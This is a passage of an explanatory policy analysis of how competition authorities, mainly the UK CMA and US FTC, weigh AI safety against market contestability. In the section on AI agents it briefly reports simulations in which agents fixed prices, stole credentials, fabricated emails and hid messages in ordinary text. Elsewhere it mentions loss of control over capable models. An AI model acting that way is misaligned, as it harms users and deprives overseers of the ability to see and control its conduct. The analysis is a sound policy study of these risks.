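# How competition authorities' studies of foundation models weigh safety against contestability

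## What do competition authorities study when they study foundation models?

Competition authorities are the public bodies that enforce the law against cartels, abuses of market power and harmful mergers. Since 2023, authorities in the UK, the US, France, India, Japan, Korea and several other places have examined the business of foundation models. These are large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that a developer trains on broad data and that many others can then adapt to their own uses. The authorities mainly want to know whether a few companies will end up controlling the technology. People who worry about the dangers of AI sometimes favour fewer developers, agreements between rivals, or tighter control over who may use a model, all of which a competition official would normally oppose.

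### From chips to chatbots

*AI Foundation Models* (2023), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes how companies build these models. Engineers cut an enormous body of text or images into small units called tokens. In pre-training, computers adjust the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model captures how the tokens tend to go together. Pre-training Meta's LLaMA, an early 2023 model, took 21 days on 2,048 specialised chips. Fine-tuning is a smaller round of training on chosen examples that makes the model better at, for example, conversation or legal documents. Producing answers with the finished model is called inference, and it is a running cost because every answer uses more computing power.

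The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that also serves as a meeting place for competition authorities, sorts the industry into five layers. They appear in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief of June 2026:

- hardware, above all the graphics chips (GPUs) that do the calculations
- cloud infrastructure, meaning data centres whose computing power other firms rent
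- data for training and fine-tuning
- the foundation models
- applications, such as chatbots and coding assistants

The layers differ a good deal in how many firms compete in them. In 2023, according to the OECD, Nvidia had 90 per cent of the GPU market and three companies had 74 per cent of the cloud market. The sums involved have also changed since the early studies. The CMA cited estimates of about $1.3 million for training GPT-3 and $10 million for Google's PaLM. The OECD puts the capital spending of the five largest US technology firms at $400 billion in 2025. That figure covers far more than training, but it gives an idea of the spending a newcomer has to compete with.

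Some companies work at several layers. Google designs AI chips, runs a cloud business, trains models and builds them into its own products. Others rely on partners. When the CMA wrote its 2023 report, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, had invested billions of dollars in it and was putting OpenAI's models into Microsoft products. Google had invested in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power. The authorities keep examining these deals because the partner is a supplier and investor but also a competitor.

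Developers also differ in how they release models. Many keep the parameters private and sell access through an interface that lets the customer's software send a prompt and get back an answer. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters so that anyone can download and run the model. Newcomers can then build on it without paying for pre-training, but the developer cannot take it back if it turns out to be dangerous.

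### Contestability and the number of firms

Contestability is how easily new or smaller firms can enter a market and challenge the leaders. Barriers to entry, which are costs or obstacles that affect newcomers more than established firms, reduce it. Contestability is easily confused with the number of firms in a market, but the two are different.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding the squares. Two equal firms score 50² + 50² = 5,000. Ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000, which suggests much more competition. Suppose an outsider must spend F to enter, expects to win N customers, pays c to serve each of them for a year, and must give each a discount s to offset the trouble of switching. If it wants to recover its spending within the year, entry is profitable only when the going price is above c + s + F/N.

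Suppose that entering the two-firm market costs $100 million, there are a million customers to win, each costs $20 to serve, and switching costs them nothing. Entry becomes profitable once the incumbents' price passes $120. Now suppose that entering the ten-firm market costs $500 million, because outsiders pay more for scarce chips, and that switching costs each customer $80. With the other figures unchanged, the threshold is $600. The ten firms may still compete hard and charge far less. But if they stop competing, through mergers or an unspoken agreement, outsiders have no reason to enter until the price passes $600, compared with $120 in the two-firm market.

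The OECD is more concerned with whether AI markets stay contestable over time than with how concentrated they are today. Its figures point to lively competition in the model layer. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of companies developing language models for cognitive tasks rose from 9 to 47, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 per cent. The number of developers on what it calls the "AI Economic Frontier" rose from 2 to 8 in three years, and developers tend to stay there for only a few months. Still, the OECD calls the market highly oligopolistic and expects the risks from chips, cloud and data to grow.

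The OECD's figure of eight counts developers on a frontier defined by the best performance available at each price, so a developer can qualify with a cheap model of middling ability. Someone studying catastrophic risk would instead want to know how many companies can build the most capable models.

### What a market study can and cannot do

A market study is an authority's inquiry into how a market works, in which no one is accused of wrongdoing. Authorities have this tool partly because, as the OECD explained in a 2025 paper, competition can suffer without anyone breaking the law, for instance because entry is expensive or customers find it hard to switch.

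Several competition authorities can compel companies to answer questions for a market study, commonly with penalties for those that refuse, according to the OECD's *Guide on Market Studies for Competition Authorities* (2018). Their powers to act on the answers are much weaker. Most studies end in recommendations to government, appeals to companies to change their behaviour, or a decision to open a separate investigation. National practice varies. The OECD's *Market Studies and other Market Analysis Tools for Competition Authorities* (2025) reports that Chile's authority does not use its studies to detect or punish unlawful conduct, and that in Austria the findings cannot serve as direct evidence in court. France's Autorité de la concurrence ended the summary of its latest opinion, *AI agents*, with a reminder that it was not prejudging any later case.

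The word "market" has a looser meaning in these studies than in a lawsuit. The CMA stated in a footnote that it had not defined any market in the legal sense and was using the word in plain English. One reason for such caution, according to the OECD, is that a published definition could affect the authority's later merger cases.

The other instruments work differently:

- In an infringement case, the authority has to prove that particular firms broke a prohibition, such as the ban on price-fixing or on abusing a dominant position. It can then order them to stop and, in most systems, fine them.
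- In merger control, officials look ahead at a single transaction and can block it or attach conditions.
- Under advance regulation, large platforms carry special duties before anyone has shown that they did something wrong. The EU's Digital Markets Act does this for the companies it calls gatekeepers. In the UK, as the CMA (2024) described the bill that became law that year, the authority can set conduct requirements for firms with "strategic market status".

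Some countries have a stronger version of the market study, usually called a market investigation, that lets the authority impose remedies without proving an infringement. Cullen International's *What are New Competition Tools and who wields them* (2026) found such powers in seven of 31 European countries. The business federation that advises the OECD objects that these powers let authorities regulate under the name of enforcement.

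The UK's CMA can hold an informal market review, a formal market study with statutory deadlines, or a market investigation with power to impose remedies. Its work on foundation models was an informal review. According to the law firm Ashurst, recent informal reviews of groceries, road fuel and veterinary services each led to a formal study or investigation, but the CMA's timetable for foundation models ends with a technical update in April 2024, followed by general monitoring. A market investigation does not guarantee an order either. The CMA's cloud investigation ended in 2025 with adverse findings but no order. As the law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *UK CMA updates and consolidates guidance on its wide-reaching markets regime*, the CMA left any remedy to its newer powers over digital platforms, which require a further investigation.

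Many of the main studies have "generative AI" in their titles. This is the common name for systems that produce text, images or code, and most of these systems run on foundation models.

| Date | Authority | Title | Legal basis | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023, updated April 2024 | CMA (UK) | AI Foundation Models: Initial Report | General review function, Enterprise Act 2002 | No |
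| November 2023 | Portuguese Competition Authority | Competition and Generative Artificial Intelligence | Issues paper under general study powers | No |
| June 2024 | Autorité de la concurrence (France) | Opinion 24-A-05 on generative AI | Own-initiative opinion, Commercial Code | No |
| September 2024 | European Commission | Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds | Policy brief after voluntary calls for contributions | No |
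| December 2024 | Korea Fair Trade Commission | Generative AI and Competition | Policy report under general study powers | No |
| January 2025 | Federal Trade Commission (US) | Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers | Section 6(b), FTC Act: compulsory information orders | No |
| June 2025 | Japan Fair Trade Commission | Report regarding Generative AI ver. 1.0 | Fact-finding survey | No |
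| October 2025 | Competition Commission of India | Market Study on Artificial Intelligence and Competition | Advocacy mandate, Competition Act 2002 | No |
| December 2025 | Autorité de la concurrence (France) | Study on the energy and environmental impact of AI | Study under advisory powers | No |
| July 2026 | Autorité de la concurrence (France) | Opinion 26-A-05 on AI agents | Opinion under advisory powers | No |

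The studies differ in scope. French officials studied cloud computing in 2023, then the inputs for training models in the Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion on the competitive functioning of the generative artificial intelligence sector* (2024), and then AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. The Indian study is broader. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition Commission released market study report*, it includes companies that only use AI, in fields such as banking, logistics and gaming.

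### Two meanings of "safety"

In these studies, "safety" often means that a product is reliable. A chatbot that invents a refund policy or gets the dose of a medicine wrong is unsafe in this sense, and consumer law deals extensively with such failures. Safety can also mean preventing catastrophic harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out large cyberattacks or escaping human control. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models of their time, try to limit such harm by testing for dangerous abilities, protecting the parameters from theft, holding back releases and monitoring use. This work is usually called frontier risk management.

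Both meanings occur in the document that launched the CMA's review in May 2023. The CMA planned to ask whether business incentives were producing "accurate and safe" models in line with consumer law. It excluded from the review artificial general intelligence, broadly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, and the "wider issues of AI alignment". Alignment usually refers to the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In its report that September, the CMA used the word for a kind of fine-tuning that brings a model's behaviour closer to what users expect and reduces biased, false or harmful output. The two meanings of safety are easy to confuse because the techniques overlap. Developers use human feedback both to make a chatbot more truthful and to make it refuse requests for help with weapons.

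This difference matters a great deal for competition policy, because little can be inferred about catastrophic risk from evidence that competition improves reliability. Customers who keep getting wrong answers can switch to another developer, so competition may well make products more reliable, at least where customers can spot the errors. But catastrophic harm would fall largely on people who never bought the product, and customers do not punish a developer for a disaster that has not happened.

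The OECD brief treats worries about security and safety as a commercial obstacle, because they could slow the adoption of AI and lead customers to buy bundles from the big integrated companies.

### Three arguments from safety

People concerned about catastrophic harm have given three logically independent reasons why competition should give way to safety, and each conflicts with a different part of competition policy.

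The safety argument for concentration is that AI would be safer with fewer developers, because they would feel less pressure to race and governments would have fewer companies to watch. An authority that accepted this argument would be more lenient about mergers between developers and worry less about barriers to entry.

The safety argument for cooperation is that rival labs must be free to coordinate to reduce risk, for example by exchanging test results, agreeing on common limits or slowing down together. The number of developers can stay as it is. Thirty labs could in principle sign the same agreement as three, though it would be harder to negotiate and police. The legal obstacle is the law on agreements between competitors, which is strictest where rivals agree to produce less.

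The safety argument for restricted access is that the developer of a dangerous model may limit who uses or copies it, by keeping the parameters secret or serving only customers it has vetted. The argument covers only what a developer does with its own model, so someone can accept it and still want dozens of competing labs. But the OECD lists "preferential or selective access to frontier models" among the main competition risks at the model layer, since it can favour large incumbents in cloud services, operating systems, cybersecurity and finance. For example, a lab might offer a model skilled at hacking only to a few large technology companies, so that they can repair their software before criminals get a similar one. Smaller security firms would then lack a tool they may need to compete. To find out whether the lab was protecting the public or its business partners, an official would have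 to examine its evidence of danger, which takes technical expertise that competition authorities have only begun to build.

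## How has the UK authority weighed safety against competition?

The UK's CMA decided at the outset to leave AI safety mostly to the government and other regulators. In the introduction to its September 2023 report, it listed safety, security, privacy, copyright and human rights as important issues that they were considering, and said it would keep to competition and consumer protection.

Safety and competition were never fully separate in the CMA's work. In March 2023, a government White Paper asked regulators, including the CMA, to apply five principles to AI, one of which was "safety, security and robustness". The CMA supported the plan and agreed that the principles should have no legal force at first. Its own 128-page report also has about a page headed "AI safety and competition", which accepts that competition might lead developers to spend too little on safety. In April 2024, the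 CMA instead stressed that competition could help make models safer.

### The safety page of 2023

The CMA began by saying that a detailed assessment of how competition policy interacts with other policies was beyond the scope of an initial review. It then named four kinds of safety concern. People may misuse models, for example for scams and fraud. Models may produce misinformation, whether or not anyone intends it. They may be biased against certain groups, particularly if the training data is biased. And they may be misaligned with their designers' intentions or with human values. The CMA did not present the list as complete, but it is what one would expect from a consumer regulator, since it includes fraud but not weapons or cyberattacks.

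The CMA expected that enforcing consumer law would help with some of these concerns, presumably because a business that misleads its customers breaks the law whether or not it uses AI. But it said that "wider safety regulation may be needed" where competition does not produce the best outcome, and gave the example of a market in which competition has not led to enough investment in AI safety.

Regulation might also have to settle conflicts between policy goals. The CMA's example is open-source models, a term it uses loosely enough to include open-weight models. It found that these models may be important for competition, but added that criminals can get hold of them more easily, for instance to write more convincing scams, and that consistent quality control and safety measures are hard to maintain when anyone can alter the model.

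The CMA said that competition can produce too little safety, which is a notable concession for a competition authority, but it did not explain why this might happen or how large the shortfall could be. It saw regulating the competitors, however many there are, as the remedy. Supporters of the safety argument for concentration would answer that competitive pressure causes the shortfall and so must be reduced. The CMA's report does not address that possibility.

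The CMA was friendlier to cooperation between labs. It described the voluntary commitments that leading developers had made to the White House in July 2023, which included sharing information on how to manage risks. It also described the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded the same month to advance safety research and identify best practices. The CMA welcomed industry action to make models safe and attached no warning about competition law. But it was welcoming research and good practice. The forum's stated aims did not include limits on what its members could train or release, so the CMA's remark can't be read as approval of a joint slowdown.

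The CMA warned that overly burdensome regulation could lead to concentration and become "a significant barrier to entry in its own right". Regulation might therefore improve safety but reduce competition, and the CMA offered no method for deciding how much is enough. In the meantime, it suggested investing in institutions that would let more outsiders study foundation models and finding ways for regulators to audit them.

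### Six principles and three risks

With the report came seven guiding principles, which the CMA merged into six the following April. They amount to this:

- Access: developers can get computing power, data and other inputs without undue restrictions.
- Diversity: the market sustains many kinds of models and business models, both open and closed.
- Choice: businesses and consumers can decide how to use models and can switch between them.
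- Fair dealing: firms do not shut out rivals, for example by bundling products or favouring their own.
- Transparency: users and the businesses that build on a model learn about its risks and limitations.
- Accountability: developers and deployers (the businesses that put models into products) take responsibility for what they control.

The last two bear on safety, mainly in the sense of reliability.

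"When we started this work, we were curious. Now, we have real concerns," Sarah Cardell, chief executive of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), said in its press release of 11 April 2024. The CMA had counted more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, and it saw three connected risks. Firms that control critical inputs might withhold them from rivals. Powerful incumbents might use their power in consumer or business markets to steer customers towards particular models. Partnerships might also strengthen or extend the market power of the companies involved.

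All three are risks to competition, but the CMA's *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024) also makes an argument about resilience that is close to a safety argument. Banks, hospitals and armed forces may come to rely on foundation models, so the CMA wanted to avoid over-dependence on a handful of firms. This conflicts with the safety argument for concentration. The CMA's argument is a good one for outages and faults, because a hospital with ten possible suppliers can cope if one fails. It applies less well to a catastrophe that any one of the ten could cause alone.

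### "Mutually reinforcing"

The technical report sets out the CMA's general view of safety policy in three paragraphs. The CMA wrote that safety, data protection and intellectual property are "not directly within" its remit, but that it has a role in these debates because they affect competition and consumers. It warned of "chilling effects" if new rules were so burdensome that only larger firms could comply. It also endorsed a House of Lords committee's recommendation to make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy, and argued that safety rules and competition can be "mutually reinforcing" as long as the rules are targeted and proportionate.

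The CMA argued that safety and competition can reinforce each other. In its view, rules that make models safer and more reliable give consumers the confidence to try more products, which helps competition. Competition in turn gives firms a reason to innovate on safety, accuracy and reliability. Elsewhere in the report, the CMA also thought accountability more likely where businesses can choose among developers that face real competition.

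Both effects are plausible, but the CMA's argument depends mostly on its condition that rules be proportionate. If the government required an expensive test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and only five companies could afford it, the CMA's warning about burdensome rules would apply. The rule might still be proportionate to the danger, but the CMA gave no way to tell. It also wrote that policy interventions should not come "at the expense of diversity and choice". Taken literally, that would put competition ahead of safety wherever the two conflict, whereas in 2023 the CMA had left it to regulation to find the right balance. These paragraphs also omit the CMA's earlier point that competition may bring too little investment in safety.

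### What the CMA heard about open models

Safety and competition conflict most sharply over open-weight models, where the CMA reported evidence from both sides. Some of the companies and experts it consulted said that openness supports safety because users can review and criticise a model. Openness also lets university researchers and others without large resources study and adapt models.

A developer argued the opposite. It said that the maker of a closed model can build safety systems at several layers and watch for harmful use. If the model is open, criminals can more easily remove the protections or fine-tune it for harmful purposes, and nobody can monitor it when it runs on a criminal's own hardware. Another participant replied, in effect, that published documentation allows outside scrutiny, so users can report bad output and the developer can improve later versions.

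The CMA concluded that open and closed models both carry risks, that both need technical and policy safeguards, and that the rules should not burden open models disproportionately. This is reasonable but incomplete, because the two sides were talking about different stages. Outside scrutiny helps a developer improve the next version, but it does not recall copies of the current one. Learning from one version to the next may be good enough for a model that sometimes writes convincing scams, but it is inadequate if the current version can already help someone build a weapon. MPs later gave this problem more weight. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists insufficient safeguards for irreversible release among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety.

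The CMA's evidence for these views was weak. It attributed most of them to unnamed stakeholders, including some developers with a commercial interest in the outcome, and reported no tests of how often people misuse either kind of model.

The CMA had also noticed that firms sometimes release early models openly and later ones under paid licences, as the French developer Mistral did in 2024. It worried that "open first, closed later" could lock customers in. It did not say how it would tell whether a developer had instead closed its models because they had become dangerous.

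### Which kinds of safety do customers pay for?

The CMA's later position depends on the claim that competition encourages safety. In the most specific version of this claim, the CMA suggested that accountability "may become a feature that firms compete on" if open and closed models both survive. Its example was a business that chooses an open model with well-documented training data to avoid infringing copyright.

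There is decent evidence for this kind of competition. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had recently promised to cover their customers against copyright and other intellectual-property claims, and companies told the CMA that such promises mattered when they chose a model. But few safety problems are like a copyright claim, where the customer is the one who gets sued and can read the promise in the contract before signing.

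Competition may not be enough to reduce wrong answers, even though customers suffer from them directly. Developers told the CMA that they were investing heavily and bringing the error rate down, but the CMA judged the evidence of progress to be mixed. It also cited a 2023 McKinsey survey in which fewer than half of respondents said their organisations were mitigating inaccuracy, the risk they considered most relevant. Some people also do not know that they are dealing with AI. In official UK statistics that the CMA quoted, only 17 per cent of adults said they could frequently recognise when they were using it.

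A footnote in the technical report is perhaps the best evidence against the CMA's optimism. Clients and investors ask about performance and accuracy, so developers have strong reasons to be open about them. The CMA heard that developers face less pressure to disclose a model's weaknesses. One participant added that effective competition requires standard benchmarks, but that these are expensive to build and firms may have little incentive to build and share them. If buyers cannot compare models on safety, a developer gains little from having the safest one.

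A simple calculation separates the effect of customers' lack of information from the effect of harm to people who aren't customers. Suppose a safety measure costs a developer k per customer, and spares each customer an expected loss of b and everyone else a loss of e per customer. Only a share q of customers can tell whether the developer has taken the measure, so the developer can charge about q × b more on average. The measure is profitable for the developer if q × b is greater than k, and worthwhile for society if b + e is greater than k.

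If a safety measure costs the developer $2 per customer and prevents $10 of losses from wrong answers, it is profitable even if only half the customers can detect it, because 0.5 × $10 = $5. A safeguard that stops criminals from using the model to attack hospitals might cost the same but save the average customer one cent and other people $50. Society gains about $48 per customer, but the developer loses about $2 even if every customer is perfectly informed, and a rival that leaves the safeguard out can undercut it by that amount. Better labels and benchmarks solve the problem of customers failing to detect measures that protect them, but they don't make the hospital safeguard profitable.

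| Harm | Who bears most of it | Can the customer check beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright claims over a model's output | The customer | Yes, in the contract |
| Wrong answers | The customer | Partly, by trying the model |
| An agent that exceeds its permissions | The customer, sometimes others | Seldom |
| Scams written with a model | The people whom the scammers deceive | Hardly, and has little reason to |
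| Help with a cyberattack or a weapon | The public | No, and has little reason to |
| Loss of control over a very capable model | Everyone | No |

The CMA's claim is strong in the top rows of the table and weak in the bottom rows, which are the ones that matter for frontier risk management. Customers do pay for some alignment, because an agent that ignores instructions annoys its owner long before it endangers anyone else, but the developer may fix only the symptoms that customers see. Banks and governments may also avoid a supplier with a bad safety record. But an accident at one lab can damage trust in the whole industry, so each developer bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness and gets only part of the benefit of its own care.

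Liability could change this calculation. The CMA observed that firms have less incentive to reduce consumer harms if nobody holds them to account for their part in the supply chain. The same reasoning applies to harms to people who never bought the product. If the developer in the example had to pay for attacks on hospitals, the $50 would become one of its own costs. The CMA's accountability principle does not extend beyond users, and in 2026 the Commons committee still listed inadequate liability and redress among its ten gaps.

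A monopolist would also save $2 by leaving the safeguard out, so none of this proves that fewer developers would do better. A monopolist could afford the safeguard more easily than a developer under pressure from rivals, but that does not give it a reason to pay. For harms to outsiders, the CMA's 2023 remark about wider safety regulation is a better guide than its later hope that competition will help.

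### The turn to growth

The alarm of April 2024 was short-lived. That November, Sarah Cardell (2024), in *Supporting growth and unlocking the opportunities of AI*, described competition as a foundation of the UK's "growth mission". According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the CMA significantly changed its enforcement and merger review priorities in 2025 to fit the government's pro-growth, pro-business agenda. It also promised businesses what it calls the "4Ps": more pace, predictability and proportionality, and a better process. It unconditionally cleared all the AI partnerships it reviewed.

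The government guides the CMA mainly through the strategic steer, a statement of wider policy goals to which the CMA should have regard while keeping its operational independence. Under the current steer, the CMA should be swift and proportionate and use its digital powers to unlock opportunities for growth, according to the CMA's Will Hayter (2026) in *On track*. In January 2026, the technology and business secretaries, Kendall and Kyle (2026), also reminded regulators in *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation* that growth was a top priority. The CMA was among the 19 regulators that received such letters, according to MLex's *UK data, competition, financial watchdogs asked to publish AI guidance* (2026). The ministers asked regulators for guidance on how existing rules apply to AI, for approval processes that work for AI products, and to consider synthetic data. Although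 the title refers to safe innovation, these requests are chiefly about making AI easier to adopt.

Cardell (2026) described the new approach in *Reimagining competition*: "Not competition for its own sake, but in service of national priorities". She said that competition might not always be the main consideration in a policy decision, which in principle leaves room for safety to come first. But the priorities she named for the CMA's work were growth and household prosperity, and by security and resilience she mostly meant supply chains, infrastructure and defence procurement.

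The CMA's casework now centres on how AI reaches users. Hayter reported that by September 2026 the CMA had three formal conduct requirements in force for Google's search business and a voluntary process with Amazon and Microsoft on cloud services. It was also investigating Microsoft's business software, partly because AI is becoming embedded in it. Saskia Koopman (2026) reported in *AI rivals not guaranteed spot on Google search screens under UK plans* that the CMA's plans would not guarantee AI assistants such as ChatGPT a place on the screens where people choose a search engine. Cardell's and Hayter's speeches do not cover frontier risk management or whether rival labs may coordinate on it.

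### Safety as a duty to customers

The CMA has come closest to addressing frontier safety in its work on AI agents. In March 2026 the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, in which the CMA works with the UK's data protection, financial and communications regulators, published a paper on the future of these agents. According to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), the paper describes simulations in which agents fixed prices, stole other users' credentials, fabricated emails and hid messages in ordinary text. Price-fixing by agents can be both a failure of alignment and a breach of competition law. The CMA had written about AI and collusion earlier that month, and Cardell has named algorithmic collusion as an enforcement priority.

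In June the forum asked for views on how to manage the risks that AI poses to consumers. According to the law firm Wiggin, the forum made clear that consumers probably cannot manage these risks alone, because AI is too complex, opaque and fast-moving. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that well-informed customers will reward the safest developer.

The CMA went further on 24 November, when Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the UK. The CMA (2026) wrote that suppliers of agents will always know far more than their customers about how the product works and what can go wrong, so they must understand and act on the risks and make their customers' safety and security central to the design. This wording is firmer than anything in the 2024 principles, and consumer law backs it. Meta had already changed its terms and conditions after talks with the CMA. But a supplier owes this duty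 to its own customers, so while it would cover a Muse user whose agent spends money without permission, it would not obviously cover a stranger whose computer the agent breaks into.

In 2023 the CMA left the wider dangers to other regulators and the government. Three years later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and lacked powers to obtain access to models or halt their deployment. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, is not a regulator and depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. According to Saskia Koopman's *AI minister warns tech giants cannot be trusted to police themselves* (2026), ministers were preparing new safety measures by October 2026.

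## What have the US agencies found, and how has Washington's view of concentration changed?

Like the CMA, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) handles both competition and consumer protection. It shares enforcement of US antitrust law with the Justice Department. Between June 2023 and January 2025, FTC staff published two posts and a report on the business of AI. They worried that a few large companies would control what AI developers need. They treated criminal misuse of AI as a drawback of openly released models, not as a reason to want fewer developers. Since then, the White House has said that concentration does not seem to be a problem, and the FTC's current chairman has voiced suspicion of AI companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption.

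### The warning of 2023

In *Generative AI Raises Competition Concerns*, a June 2023 post, FTC staff named three inputs that could decide who can compete: data, skilled people and computing power. Established companies have collected data from their users for years. Few engineers know how to build a large model, and powerful employers may try to stop them from leaving. Newcomers usually rent computing power from one of only a handful of cloud companies.

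Staff then described how a company that controls these inputs might abuse its position. It could bundle a new AI product with one that customers already depend on, or buy young rivals. A cloud company with its own AI products could give competing developers worse terms, or charge them heavily for moving their data elsewhere. Staff did not allege that any company had done any of these things with generative AI.

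Staff hoped that open-source models might help newcomers. In image generation, open models had soon overtaken the proprietary ones that inspired them, and almost anyone could adapt them on ordinary hardware. The post's only mention of misuse is that malicious users removed the restrictions developers had built into open image tools and made intimate images of people without their consent. Staff drew no policy conclusion from this and turned next to the "open first, closed later" tactic that also worried the CMA.

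### Open models in the summer of 2024

The FTC's technology staff returned to the subject on 10 July 2024 with *On Open-Weights Foundation Models*. Staff expected open-weight models to increase competition and choice, reduce costs, and, when run on the consumer's own device, potentially improve "privacy, security, and auditability". But lower costs also help criminals, and staff mentioned "spam, scams, and other harmful uses". Tech Policy Press reported that staff also warned companies against abusing temporary or partial openness. Jung (2024), in *Comments of Andy Jung at the FTC Open Commission Meeting*, quoted the post with approval on behalf of the think tank TechFreedom.

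For the FTC, security was an argument for openness because it meant the security of consumers and their data. In frontier risk management, security often means keeping a model's parameters secret, which rules out publishing them.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to January 2025, argued for openness in a speech to start-up founders on 25 July 2024, two days after the US agencies signed a joint statement on AI competition with their British and European counterparts. Khan (2024), in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, said that open-weight models could free start-ups from the "arbitrary whims" of closed developers and cloud companies. She also warned that developers may close their models once they have locked in their users, that licences may prevent real competition, and that bad actors may use open models to clone voices for fraud or to make sexual images of people, including children.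 Khan stressed that such abuse was already happening, but she remained committed to openness. She did not discuss weapons, cyberattacks, or whether a developer might have a good safety reason to keep a model closed.

Jung argued that the FTC could deal with the harms under its existing powers, and opposed a California bill, SB 1047, that he thought would discourage open models. Those powers include a ban on unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or to competition. American consumer law therefore already has a test for weighing harm against benefits to competition, whereas the CMA did not offer one.

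The test works better for scams than for catastrophes. Suppose that releasing a model openly saves consumers $500 million a year and causes $200 million in unavoidable scam losses. The release passes, even though the savings and the losses fall on different people. Now suppose the model also has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of helping someone cause $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, twice the savings. But the developer would argue that a one-in-a-thousand event is not "likely", and the FTC would have to defend a probability that nobody can measure well.

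The clearest safety argument about concentration came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, in its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), published on 30 July. The NTIA warned in the chapter *Competition, Innovation, and Research* that the market might tend towards monopoly or oligopoly. It noted that Meta alone expected to spend over $7 billion on chips that year, while the request for a national AI research facility was $2.6 billion over six years.

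The NTIA connected this to "algorithmic monoculture", where a vast range of products depends on one or a few models. A flaw in one model may then affect every product built on it, and those products can fail together. Like the CMA's resilience argument, this is a safety reason against concentration that holds for ordinary failures but not for a disaster that one model could cause alone.

The NTIA's argument also only partly supports having more developers. The agency recognised that a popular open-weight model could itself create a monoculture, since a hundred companies might build on it and inherit the same flaws. It doubted that open weights would have much effect on the most advanced part of the industry, where computing power remains scarce, and warned that they could make the market look more diverse than it is.

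### What the contracts contained

The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is based on better evidence than most of the market studies. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the commission demand written answers and documents from a company without a specific law-enforcement purpose. In January 2024 it sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), and Anthropic, and the five companies supplied information until September. The FTC asked for the agreements, the reasons for them, internal analyses of competition, and evidence of each cloud company's influence over its partner, including over product launches.

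Staff had to keep the companies' information confidential, so they blacked out many passages and often wrote "at least one partnership" without naming it. The financial totals come from public statements and press reports.

| Partnership | Investment in the developer | Developer's promised spending on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise tied to the latest $4 billion invested |
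| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Staff used the term "circular spending" for deals in which a cloud company invests in an AI developer that commits to spending money on the investor's cloud services. Google's reported investment in Anthropic was smaller than the amount Anthropic reportedly promised to spend with Google. The cloud company has to pay for chips and electricity out of that money, so it isn't all profit, but the arrangement limits how much the investor can lose. One cloud company wrote internally that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself.

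The investors got equity in the developers or a share of their revenue, along with other rights, in return for cheap computing power. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024. At least one developer had to make sure the models on its partner's cloud matched those it sold directly, so in effect it could not release a new model itself before offering it there.

The partners also shared a great deal of information. Multiple partnerships gave the cloud companies access to core technology, and at least one let the partners place engineers in each other's teams. One cloud company planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. Staff quoted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have all the rights it needed to continue the work.

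Staff picked out three areas to watch:

- **Inputs.** A cloud company might favour its partner when computing power is short. In 2023 one of them wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. The partnerships might also draw scarce engineers into a few firms.
- **Switching costs.** Contracts and specialised chips can tie a developer to one cloud. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later.
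- **Sensitive information.** All three cloud companies build models themselves, so they could use what they learn from a partner to compete with it.

Staff did not conclude that the partnerships had harmed competition. They wrote that assessing harm would need evidence from other companies and was beyond the report's scope.

### One mention of safety in forty pages

Outside the footnotes, the word "safety" appears once in the staff report, in a quotation from a Microsoft spokesperson. When the company gave up its observer seat, the spokesperson said that regular meetings would continue, partly to ensure "stronger collaboration across safety and security". Elsewhere, staff wrote that developers try to reduce "harm and errors". They cited an Anthropic post, *Frontier Model Security*, only to support the point that models and training methods are valuable intellectual property.

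In the quotation about the meetings, safety is one of the stated reasons why OpenAI would keep sharing information with a competitor. Two companies running the same model have good reason to tell each other about attacks and dangerous behaviour. But a meeting about safety could also give a competitor an early look at the next model, which is the kind of advantage that concerned the FTC. FTC staff did not suggest that safety was a pretext, nor did they examine whether it was a good reason for the sharing.

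Some of the contract terms also bear on catastrophic risk. If a second company holds copies of an advanced model, a thief has another place to steal it from. A lab that must launch on its partner's cloud and its own service at the same time may find it harder to start with a small group of vetted users. But a large cloud company may guard a model better than a young lab could. The FTC had the power to collect documents on these issues, but it asked about influence and competition.

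### Two commissioners object

The commission released the report on 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to office. In the FTC press release, Khan said it showed how such partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of inputs. The staff's wording was more tentative, mostly describing what "could" or "might" happen.

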